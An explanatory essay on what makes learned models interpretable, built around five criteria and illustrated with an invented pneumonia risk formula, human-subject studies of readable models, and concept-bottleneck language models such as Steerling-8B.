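# What Makes a Learned Model Interpretable: Transparency, Retraceability, Verifiability, Plausibility and Causal Understanding

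## Learned models, explanations and the five criteria

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model that a computer has fitted to data, or understand that model's individual outputs. Hospitals, banks, courts and laboratories ask for it, but the research field that tries to supply it, usually called explainable AI, has no agreed definition. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes interpretability as the ability to explain or present things to people in terms they can understand. This leaves open what needs explaining and how anyone would check the explanation. A person who asks for an interpretable model may want to read the model, trace an output back to its sources, check an explanation, see whether the model agrees with what doctors or engineers already know, or find out what causes what. A model can meet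 some of these requests without meeting the others.

### A small invented model

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters are fitted to data. The inputs are features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age, and the output is a prediction. The parameters are the numbers inside the function, and training is the search for values that bring the predictions as close as possible to known answers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) expresses this search as choosing θ to minimise L(f(z; θ), y), which does not require anyone to understand the function f. Here z is the input, y the correct answer, θ the parameters of f and L a measure of error.

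The following model is invented. No hospital uses it and its numbers come from no data set. It estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die:

log-odds of death = −3 + 0.04 × (age − 50) + 0.8 if blood pressure is low − 0.5 if the patient has asthma

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians like this scale because separate contributions add up on it, and the total can be converted back to a probability with risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). An imaginary hospital flags a patient for closer attention when the risk exceeds 10%. The model has three features (age, blood pressure and asthma) and four fitted parameters (−3, 0.04, 0.8 and −0.5). The hospital chose the 10% threshold, so it is not a fitted parameter.

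For a patient aged 70 with low blood pressure and asthma, age adds 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 to the log-odds, low blood pressure adds another 0.8, and asthma subtracts 0.5. The log-odds are −3 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.9, which is a risk of 13.0%, so the hospital flags the patient. Without asthma, the same patient would have log-odds of −1.4 and a risk of 19.8%, and the hospital would still flag them. A patient aged 60 with low blood pressure has a risk of 9.1% with asthma and 14.2% without it, so the hospital would flag this patient only if the record did not list asthma.

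The minus sign in front of asthma looks odd, because asthma is a disease of the airways and most people would expect it to make pneumonia more dangerous. The formula doesn't show why the sign is negative. That question belongs to the later discussion of plausibility and causes.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is a statement, list of scores, picture or rule given to a person as the reason for a model's output or behaviour. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, while a local explanation covers one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the difference with a scientist who wants to know which features govern how galaxies form and an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused their loan. The pneumonia model's formula is a global explanation. A local explanation for the 70-year-old is the list "age +0.8, low blood pressure +0.8, asthma −0.5". A list like this,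 which gives each input's contribution as a number, is called a feature attribution.

Even in this simple list, the contributions are relative to a chosen baseline, a patient aged 50 with normal blood pressure and no asthma. Rewriting the formula around age 70, with −2.2 in place of −3 and (age − 70) in place of (age − 50), leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces this patient's age contribution from 0.8 to zero. Both lists are correct, but a reader who does not know the baseline will misread them.

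Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, such as the pneumonia formula, are simple enough, or structured in such a way, that their own parts serve as the explanation. For others, such as a neural network with millions of parameters, developers usually add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, call the built-in kind "ante-hoc" and give linear regression and decision trees as typical cases. Their main example of the post-hoc kind is LIME, which fits a small, simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single case. LIME is local, but post-hoc explanations can also be global. For example, an analyst can train one decision tree to imitate a neural network across all its inputs and then read the tree.

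A person who reads a built-in explanation is reading the model that computes the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it inaccurately, but it lets the developer keep whichever model predicts best.

Writers do not agree on names for these two kinds. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in reserving "interpretable" for models that people can understand as built and "explainable" for opaque models with post-hoc explanations attached, but they note that many authors do not distinguish between the words. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, a 2026 paper on software requirements, names this confusion as a source of difficulty early in the work and ultimately treats interpretability as a matter of keeping the right records.

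### Why accuracy on test data is not enough

Developers normally judge a learned model by holding back part of the data as a test set. They fit the parameters on the rest, the training set, and then measure errors on the test set. A good test score is evidence that the model has picked up a pattern and has not just memorised its training examples. But this evidence applies only to cases from the same source and to the kind of error that the developers chose to measure.

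Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that computing such a score requires only the model's predictions and the correct answers. People who also ask for an interpretation must therefore want something that these data do not contain. Lipton concludes that the demand for interpretability arises when the formal objective of training, good performance on test data, does not reflect the real consequences of using the model.

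The two can differ because some goals are hard to express as a number. In Lipton's hiring example, an employer wants productivity but also ethical and lawful decisions, and cannot directly optimise the last two. They can also differ because the world changes between training and use, sometimes because of the model. Borrowers who know how credit scores work can ask for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio without changing their ability to repay. Lipton also cites a real pneumonia model whose predictions depended on treatment that would have changed if the model had been used in triage.

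Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that people need explanations when they have not managed to state the whole problem formally. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain. If a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment, the problem is incomplete, and a margin of error would not show the omission. By the same reasoning, they suggest that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because the system has been studied and used long enough to be trusted.

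Lipton accepts that, by this reasoning, the value of interpretability depends on the circumstances. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Lipton adds that better training objectives could directly close some of the gap. The case for interpretability therefore seems strongest where nobody knows how to specify the real goal, and it weakens as objectives and testing improve.

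### Thirty years of lists

People wanted to follow a machine's reasoning before today's methods existed. Holzinger and colleagues give the example of MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that identified bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It applied logical inference to symbols that people could read, and it could print a trace of its inference steps. Hospitals never used it in routine care. For learned models, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, trace the lists of desirable qualities to a 1995 paper by Andrews and others, who already asked that an explanation method give equivalent results when repeated.

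Lipton's 2016 list consists of trust, causality, transferability to new conditions, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim listed fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, causality, usability and trust. Trust, causality and fairness are on both lists, and transferability is close to robustness, but Lipton's list does not include privacy. The two papers also use "causality" differently. Lipton discusses researchers who study a model's associations to find hypotheses they can test by experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term more strictly, to mean that a change the model predicts will occur in the real system.

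Two lists from 2019 diverge further. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, propose three criteria:

- predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data;
- descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation method captures what the model has learned;
- relevancy, which is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

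They treat stability under small changes to the model or data as a precondition for any interpretation, and they consider causal inference a related but distinct subject. Holzinger and colleagues, writing about medicine in the same year, by contrast make causal understanding central. They want doctors to be able to retrace a machine's decision on demand, and they coin the word "causability" for how well an explanation gives an expert causal understanding.

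Later attempts to reconcile the lists of criteria have mostly documented how much they disagree. Marcinkevičs and Vogt merged several lists in 2020 and called the entries "diverse and often contradicting". Dembinsky and colleagues tabulated 30 reviews and found substantial overlap in the core ideas, along with gaps and inconsistent names. For instance, different authors use continuity, stability or robustness for the requirement that similar cases receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues' own list has seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They also collected tests of explanation quality from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly test fidelity, the match between explanation and model, and only two directly test consistency, which Andrews and others had asked for in 1995.

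The international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) also acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in TS 6254, a technical specification from September 2025. They adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term and define it as a property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Formal theory has not settled which conditions make a model interpretable either. *The Standard Interpretable Model* still describes this as an open question and proposes its own formalism to answer it.

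Part of the mismatch arises because the lists describe different kinds of things. Most entries from Lipton and from Doshi-Velez and Kim are things people hope to gain from interpretability. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven qualities of an explanation and deliberately leave out qualities of the model. Murdoch and colleagues mix different kinds of criteria, since predictive accuracy is a quality of the model and relevancy depends on the audience.

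### The five criteria

The five criteria below are a working list assembled from this literature. No standards body has adopted them.

- Transparency is the degree to which a person can understand the model's own workings, as a whole or part by part.
- Retraceability is the ability to follow an output back through the steps, records and data that produced it.
- Verifiability is the ability to test or prove whether an explanation is true, and it includes stability, meaning that the explanation stays the same under small changes to the input, the data or the training run.
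- Plausibility is agreement with what people know of the domain or, in a second sense, how convincing an explanation is to them.
- Causal understanding is knowledge of what would change, in the model's output or in the world, if someone set an input, an internal value or a real condition to a chosen value.

Fairness, privacy and trust are not among the five criteria because they are purposes that the criteria can serve. For example, a regulator may need several of the criteria to find out whether a lending model is fair. The table shows roughly where each criterion appears in the earlier work; a dash means the work has no clear counterpart among its main criteria.

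| Criterion | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Murdoch and colleagues | Holzinger and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A property of models, at three levels | Only in the definition | "Model-based" interpretability | Ante-hoc systems | Outside the review's scope |
| Retraceability | – | – | – | Named as a requirement | – |
| Verifiability | – | – | Descriptive accuracy, stability | – | Fidelity, continuity, consistency |
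| Plausibility | A warning that plausible explanations can mislead | – | – | – | Plausibility |
| Causal understanding | Causality | Causality | A separate subject | Causability | – |

The criteria overlap, and there are disputes within each one. Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, matters to both verifiability and causal understanding. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the concept is not fully specified, so researchers must make substantive choices before they can measure it.

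Still, one small model can meet some of the criteria and fail others. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) attributes interpretability mainly to a model's form rather than its particular numbers, so Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is 1. By that reasoning, the pneumonia formula would be as transparent with +0.5 for asthma as with −0.5. A doctor would find both versions equally easy to follow but would probably believe only the one with +0.5.

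## Transparency: can a person read the model, and at what cost in accuracy?

The pneumonia formula is easy to follow because it is short and its parts have plain meanings. A model can have one of these properties without the other. Lipton calls the first simulatability and the second decomposability, and adds a third level of transparency, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure.

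### Three levels of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. The pneumonia formula passes easily. A doctor does not even need the exponential function, because a risk above 10% means log-odds above −2.197. Solving the formula for age at that point reduces the hospital's whole flagging rule to four ages:

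- 51 for patients with low blood pressure and no asthma;
- 63 for patients with both;
- 71 for patients with neither;
- 83 for patients with asthma and normal blood pressure.

The hospital flags everyone who has reached the age set for their group. Few models are small enough to fit on a pocket card, and Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective. But human patience varies by at most a few orders of magnitude, far less than the size of models does.

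A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the pneumonia formula, each extra year of age raises the odds of death by about 4%, low blood pressure multiplies them by 2.2, and asthma multiplies them by 0.61. A reader still has to know what blood pressure the hospital counts as low. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too far, because a weight depends on which other features the developers included. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The asthma weight of −0.5, which gives the 0.61 multiplier, compares patients of the same age and blood pressure status, and adding another feature could change it.

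Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure behaves. If the hospital fitted its formula by logistic regression, the standard method for formulas of this form, the training error has a single lowest point, so two analysts with the same data would get the same four parameters. This assumes that no feature duplicates another and that the features do not perfectly separate the patients who died from those who survived. Lipton contrasts this with neural networks, whose training methods work well in practice, although nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. Algorithmic transparency is the level that helps a reader least with the finished model, because knowing that −0.5 is the best-fitting weight does not explain what the weight means.

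### Four hard cases

The levels come apart once models get larger or their inputs get stranger.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with 10,000 named inputs | Usually not | Yes, with care | Yes |
| Very deep decision tree | One prediction at a time | Yes | Partly |
| Linear model with three unreadable inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
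| Neural network with published weights | No | No | No |

A person who needs five seconds to multiply an input by its weight and add the result would take about 14 hours to work through a linear model with 10,000 inputs. The work is much shorter if the inputs are word counts, because a short document has perhaps fifty different words and every other term in the sum is zero. Developers can also fit the model with the lasso, a method that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Without many zeros, each weight still describes the effect of changing one input while the other 9,999 stay fixed, but in a medical model that change may produce a combination of values that no real patient has had.

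A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A tree 30 levels deep can have more than a billion endpoints, but any one patient passes through at most 30 questions. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the total size of the model and one for the work behind a single prediction. A doctor could follow one patient's path through the deep tree and still not know whether asthma generally raises or lowers the predicted risk, because the question about asthma may appear in thousands of places. The usual training methods are also only partly transparent, because picking the best question at each point is easy to understand but does not guarantee the best tree.

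Now suppose the hospital's software compresses 200 laboratory measurements into three numbers and feeds those into a linear formula. The arithmetic is as easy as before, but a doctor learns nothing from doing it because the three numbers have no medical meaning. Lipton thinks developers often run into this case. Neural networks can work on raw data, whereas linear models may need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well, as they did in a study of hospital time series that Lipton cites. A developer who picks the linear model may therefore gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability.

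Publishing a neural network's weights lets anyone inspect them, but reading eight billion parameters at one per second would take about 250 years, and the individual numbers would still have no intuitive explanation. Publication removes secrecy, which is a separate obstacle. A three-line formula that a bank keeps secret is still transparent to the staff who have it.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. When a developer calls a model interpretable "because it is linear", it is useful to ask how many inputs it has and what they are.

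### Do readable models help the people who use them?

To test whether a person can simulate a model, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output. But if the model is usually right, people can score well by solving the problem themselves and ignoring the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore balances cases the model gets right with cases it gets wrong, and includes a comparison group that sees the same examples without explanations. It also tests whether people can predict what the model will do after an edit to the input.

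*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on readable models covered here. There were four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on estimating New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with all eight available features. Within each group, some saw the weights ($350,000 per bathroom, for example) and others saw only the predictions. A further group had no model. The researchers chose ten ordinary test apartments on which both models gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed.

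For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than everyone else (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that people can simulate small, visible formulas in practice. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5). Following it would have helped them, because the model's estimates were more accurate than theirs on average.

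Participants also saw two apartments meant to test whether they would catch a mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price *less* than participants who could not (p = 0.003). For the less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

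The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard that there would be a model, and could then revise their prices. The researchers measured how far people moved with a quantity known as weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. This measure did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either. But this time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the mistakes.

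Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and that pricing the apartments first had made them look at it. They also considered that people who could simulate the model well might have anchored on the price they had already written down, which was too high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the message, but there was no significant difference when it was shown. Since they did worse even though nobody had guessed the model's output first, distraction seems the better explanation.

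These results apply to members of the public who price apartments with one kind of linear model, and the researchers say that results might differ for doctors, data scientists or other tasks. I expect the distraction effect to depend heavily on the screen design, because one line of text removed it.

Transparency also helped in designing the experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weight on bathrooms which apartments the model would overprice, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. But auditing a formula at leisure is a different job from using it on one case after another. A doctor who reviews the pneumonia model before the hospital adopts it could easily notice the minus sign on asthma, but may overlook an unusual patient when the same formula appears next to every patient's record.

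Readability might still make people more willing to use a model. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Their model was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

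Showing some participants the curves had no significant effect on whether they chose to use the model or on their average error (108.75 bicycles against 115.90, p = 0.09). Letting people adjust the model's predictions did make them more willing to use it. The study was a conceptual replication of earlier work on people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, so it does not show whether the error-detection results from the apartment experiments would replicate.

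*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a more favourable result from medicine. It studied people who mark arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' recordings. Transparent assistance improved their F1 score, which combines the share of real events they found with the share of their marks that were correct, by an average of 18% relative to opaque assistance. The gain was about 30% when the assistance served as quality control. Participants also rated the transparent version as more useful and easier to validate, but its advantage in counting arousals was not significant. The study is only indirect evidence for readable models, because software can offer transparent assistance by attaching explanations to an opaque model. The larger gain in quality control fits the third apartment experiment, where people looked at each case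 before they saw the model.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

The usual objection to readable models is that they predict worse, and part of the argument is mathematical. A developer who accepts only short formulas searches a smaller set of functions, and the best function in that set cannot fit the training data better than the best function in a larger set that includes the smaller one. But a flexible model may also fit chance patterns in its training data, so it won't necessarily predict better for new patients. Lipton is still wary of giving up predictive power, and points out that winning doctors' trust with transparent models could conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care.

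Cynthia Rudin's reply, from 2019, relies on what researchers call the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of a model f, f* is the best model available, and ε is the extra error that someone is willing to accept, then the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Suppose the best possible model for 1,000 invented pneumonia patients makes 100 wrong predictions, and the hospital would accept five more. The Rashomon set then contains every model with at most 105 wrong predictions. It might include a neural network, a combination of 500 decision trees, the four-parameter formula and a version of that formula without asthma. Rudin argues that the Rashomon set is large for many data sets, and that a large set often includes at least one model people can read. Developers should therefore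 look for a readable model before they use an opaque one for high-stakes decisions.

The first step has some support. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Semenova and others that found these sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures. The second step is less secure, because a large set may not contain a readable model, and someone still has to find it if it does. The argument looks strongest for noisy data with meaningful columns, where many models reach about the same limit in accuracy. It looks weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means very little, so a short formula has no useful inputs to add up.

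When many models are equally accurate, an explanation of any one of them is also less informative. A readable model shows how it reaches its own predictions, but another model with the same accuracy may rely on different features. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a serious problem for post-hoc explanations.

Most of the evidence for Rudin's view comes from tabular data, meaning data in rows and named columns. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted re-arrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. Sven Kruschel and others compared seven types of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In the apartment experiments, a linear model with two features was almost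 as accurate as one with eight. These results make it hard to defend the general claim that readable models must predict worse, though a readable model may still be less accurate in a particular application.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the trade-off as heavily debated and also considers how well the clinician and the model perform together. When developers retrain an opaque model, clinicians cannot easily tell how its behaviour has changed, so their sense of when to rely on it goes out of date. A slightly less accurate model whose changes they can read might therefore lead to better decisions overall. This is plausible but uncertain, since visible weights did not improve people's final estimates in the apartment experiments.

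### A language model with a readable stage

Language models are a hard test for Rudin's argument because they work on raw text and have billions of parameters. In an August 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and one stage designed to be readable by people.

An ordinary language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The output layer then gives every candidate token y a score, or logit, by multiplying h by that token's own list of weights:

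ℓ_y = h · W_y

A higher logit makes the token more likely. This last step is a linear model, but the numbers in h are unlabeled, so it is like the formula with unreadable laboratory inputs.

A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a prediction to pass through variables named after concepts people understand. In the original design, which Koh and others proposed in 2020, a network first predicts these variables and a simple function then predicts the answer from them. A pneumonia network might score a chest X-ray for "fluid in the lungs" and "enlarged heart", then calculate a risk from the weighted sum of those scores. A fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything needed for a prediction, so later designs added unlabeled variables.

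Steerling-8B uses an additive version of this idea, which works as follows:

1. Before training, Guide Labs' annotation software labels passages of the training text with about 33,700 named concepts, such as topics and tones of writing.
2. For each position in a text, the main network computes the hidden state h as usual.
3. A small network estimates from h how active each named concept is. Another does the same for roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels.
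4. Every concept has its own vector, a list of numbers as long as h. The model multiplies each vector by the concept's activity and adds up the results, which gives k̂ for the named concepts and û for the unnamed ones.
5. The part of h that the concepts do not account for is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.
6. The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε, and because it is linear, each logit splits into three parts:

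ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

In the finished model, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones enter the sums. In an invented example, the token "penicillin" has a logit of 4.6, made up of +2.1 from a concept for antibiotics, +0.6 from one for hospital care, +1.5 from unnamed concepts and +0.4 from the residual.

This equation would hold for any concepts, even useless ones, because the residual is whatever is left over. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual would make the decomposition exact but "practically vacuous". They therefore penalise the model during training when its concept estimates don't match the labels, when the unnamed concepts fail to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, and when the two kinds of concept carry overlapping information. They also switch off the residual at random so that the model learns not to depend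 on it.

The concepts' contribution is the share of the total that does not come from the residual, where the total is the sum of the sizes of the three parts, ignoring signs. In the invented example, this is 4.2 out of 4.6, or 91%. For the Steerling-8B base model, the average is 87.6%. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with ready-made human names is smaller.

The names did fairly well in a small study. People shown only a concept's most characteristic words found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%, and the rest were borderline. In blind ratings on 34 concepts, the software's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants.

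### What the readable stage costs

Madsen and colleagues measured the cost by training two kinds of language model with and without the concept stage, over three orders of magnitude of compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training. One kind predicts the next token. The other, which includes Steerling-8B, fills in hidden tokens within blocks of text. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving more text to the smaller ones, and estimated the size with the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error on held-out text. They then fitted a power law to the lowest losses:

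lowest loss = a × C^α

Here C is compute, and a more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Adding concepts changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for block-filling models. Madsen and colleagues describe the drop in performance from the concept stage as a small, fixed offset for each kind of model, and conclude that it does not grow with scale.

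The steeper slopes are partly an artefact, as they acknowledge. The list of concepts is equally long at every scale, so the concept stage takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at an unusual disadvantage, and the fitted line falls more steeply as that disadvantage fades. The experiment is good evidence against a penalty that keeps growing over the range they tested, but weaker evidence about the penalty's exact size in a large model. Their best extrapolation from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was somewhat worse, at 2.72.

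At full size, they compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the concept stage. The six comparison models were open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scored about 11% lower in relative terms, close to the "approximately 10%" in the paper. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests. On a different set of tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, about 26% below the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

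These comparisons mix the effect of the concept stage with differences in data, compute and training methods. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so nobody yet knows how much accuracy this design would lose in a frontier model.

One smaller test suggests that a stricter constraint does reduce capability. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, so that every prediction went entirely through the concepts, but the model lost enough capability that they decided to keep it.

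They also write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A user can see that a concept for antibiotics raised the score of "penicillin", but not how billions of parameters activated that concept from the preceding text. In Lipton's terms, Steerling-8B is not simulatable, and it is decomposable only in its last step and only as far as the concept names are accurate. In their example, a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its name incomplete. They set out formal conditions for when attributing an output to concepts is faithful, which help determine whether the stated reasons drive the output.

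### Other models trained to be readable

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, PRISM, with a similar last step that uses examples in place of named concepts. PRISM compares the hidden state with a bank of learned prototypes, each close to a group of similar passages in the training data. It keeps only the few closest matches, and each logit is the sum of their contributions and a residual. At sizes from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, these models either beat matched conventional models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. The comparison is more direct than the one for Steerling-8B because the conventional models were matched, but the models are smaller. Two of the paper's four authors work at Guide Labs and two at Harvard, with the lead author affiliated to both, so the paper is not fully independent support for the approach.

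Ley and colleagues explicitly use the idea behind the Rashomon set, that many language models can reach about the same loss with different internal structures. They looked for training settings that would favour a readable structure. In experiments on simple children's stories, they varied the number of prototypes, how many could be active at once and how strongly training tied them to real passages. These changes made the prototypes much more specific, with little change in loss.

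PRISM and Steerling-8B both leave the main network as opaque as before. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable with weight-sparse transformers, language models whose training forces most weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For several simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. This approach did involve a trade-off, since at a given size, sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

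## Retraceability: following an output back to its steps, records and data

People can sometimes trace an output even when they cannot read the model that produced it. Tracing can mean following the inference steps from input to output, consulting records of how developers built and ran the model, or finding the training examples behind the output. A hospital that can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

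### The chain of inference steps

MYCIN, the 1970s medical expert system, could print its inference steps because it reasoned with rules that people had written. A similar system might contain the rules "if the patient is over 65 and has low blood pressure, the risk is high" and "if the risk is high, flag the patient". For a 70-year-old with low blood pressure, the trace would list both rules and the facts that triggered them. A doctor who disagreed with the result could find the rule at fault and ask its author why they wrote it.

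Holzinger and colleagues treat early systems of this kind as the standard for comprehensible, retraceable AI. They ask the same of learned models, although they note that human experts often cannot explain their own decisions. They also report that rules coped poorly with real-world uncertainty, and that MYCIN may have stayed out of routine care because it was a stand-alone program whose knowledge base took a lot of work to maintain.

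Learned models also produce their outputs through a chain of steps. The pneumonia formula computes one short sum and converts it to a risk. Software could also record every step of a neural network, but an eight-billion-parameter language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. The trace would be complete and exact, but no single multiplication is a claim that a doctor could dispute. A step-by-step trace is therefore useful only to the extent that the model is transparent. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. These written steps resemble MYCIN's trace, but they do not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer.

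### Records of data, code and settings

Provenance means the origin and history of something. For a learned model, it covers where the data came from, who cleaned and labelled them, which code and settings the developers used, and which version of the model produced a given output. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records in 2013. It has three basic classes:

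- An entity is a thing, such as a data table or a fitted model.
- An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as cleaning a table or training a model.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with responsibility for an activity.

Links connect the three. The record for the pneumonia model might show that a training run used a cleaned table of patients and generated the formula, and that a particular analyst was responsible for it. An auditor could follow the links from the formula back to the training run, the cleaned table, the cleaning script and finally the original hospital records.

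*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (April 2026) uses this vocabulary to turn interpretability into something an engineer can check. Software engineers distinguish between functional requirements, which are things a system must do, and non-functional requirements, which are qualities it must have. Interpretability is a quality with no agreed measure, so the paper replaces it with functional requirements to save particular records. For a linear regression with one input, these records are the training data, the test data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted function.

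The researchers then used the saved records to rebuild the regression in Microsoft Excel. They removed the empty data points, standardised the input variable and ran Excel's regression tool, which gave the same line as the original Python code. This is a good test of the records because it shows that someone with different software can repeat the training. But this is about the easiest case possible, since the model has one input and the best-fitting line is unique.

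Their second experiment used a classifier that predicted whether a person had a high income. The required records also included the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that would have changed the prediction. The researchers could not simulate this model from its records. They used the counterfactuals to map which inputs led to which prediction, and concluded that the model met its interpretability requirement. This conclusion seems too generous, because checking the requirements only confirms that certain files exist, and nobody checked the accuracy of the counterfactuals used to explain the model.

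Even simple records can be hard to keep correctly. The provenance software in these experiments had no place for preprocessing steps, so the researchers recorded them as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect. They found no tool that could correctly track everything they needed.

Publishing the source code does not solve the problem either, according to *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives examples of easily overlooked details that affect image models, including a flaw in how popular software resizes pictures and a default way of padding image edges that can create blind spots for small objects. Developers often publish a datasheet, which describes a data set, or a model card, which describes a model's intended use, training data and test results. These help a buyer decide whether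 a model is suitable, but an engineer who wants to retrain it needs more specific instructions.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation.

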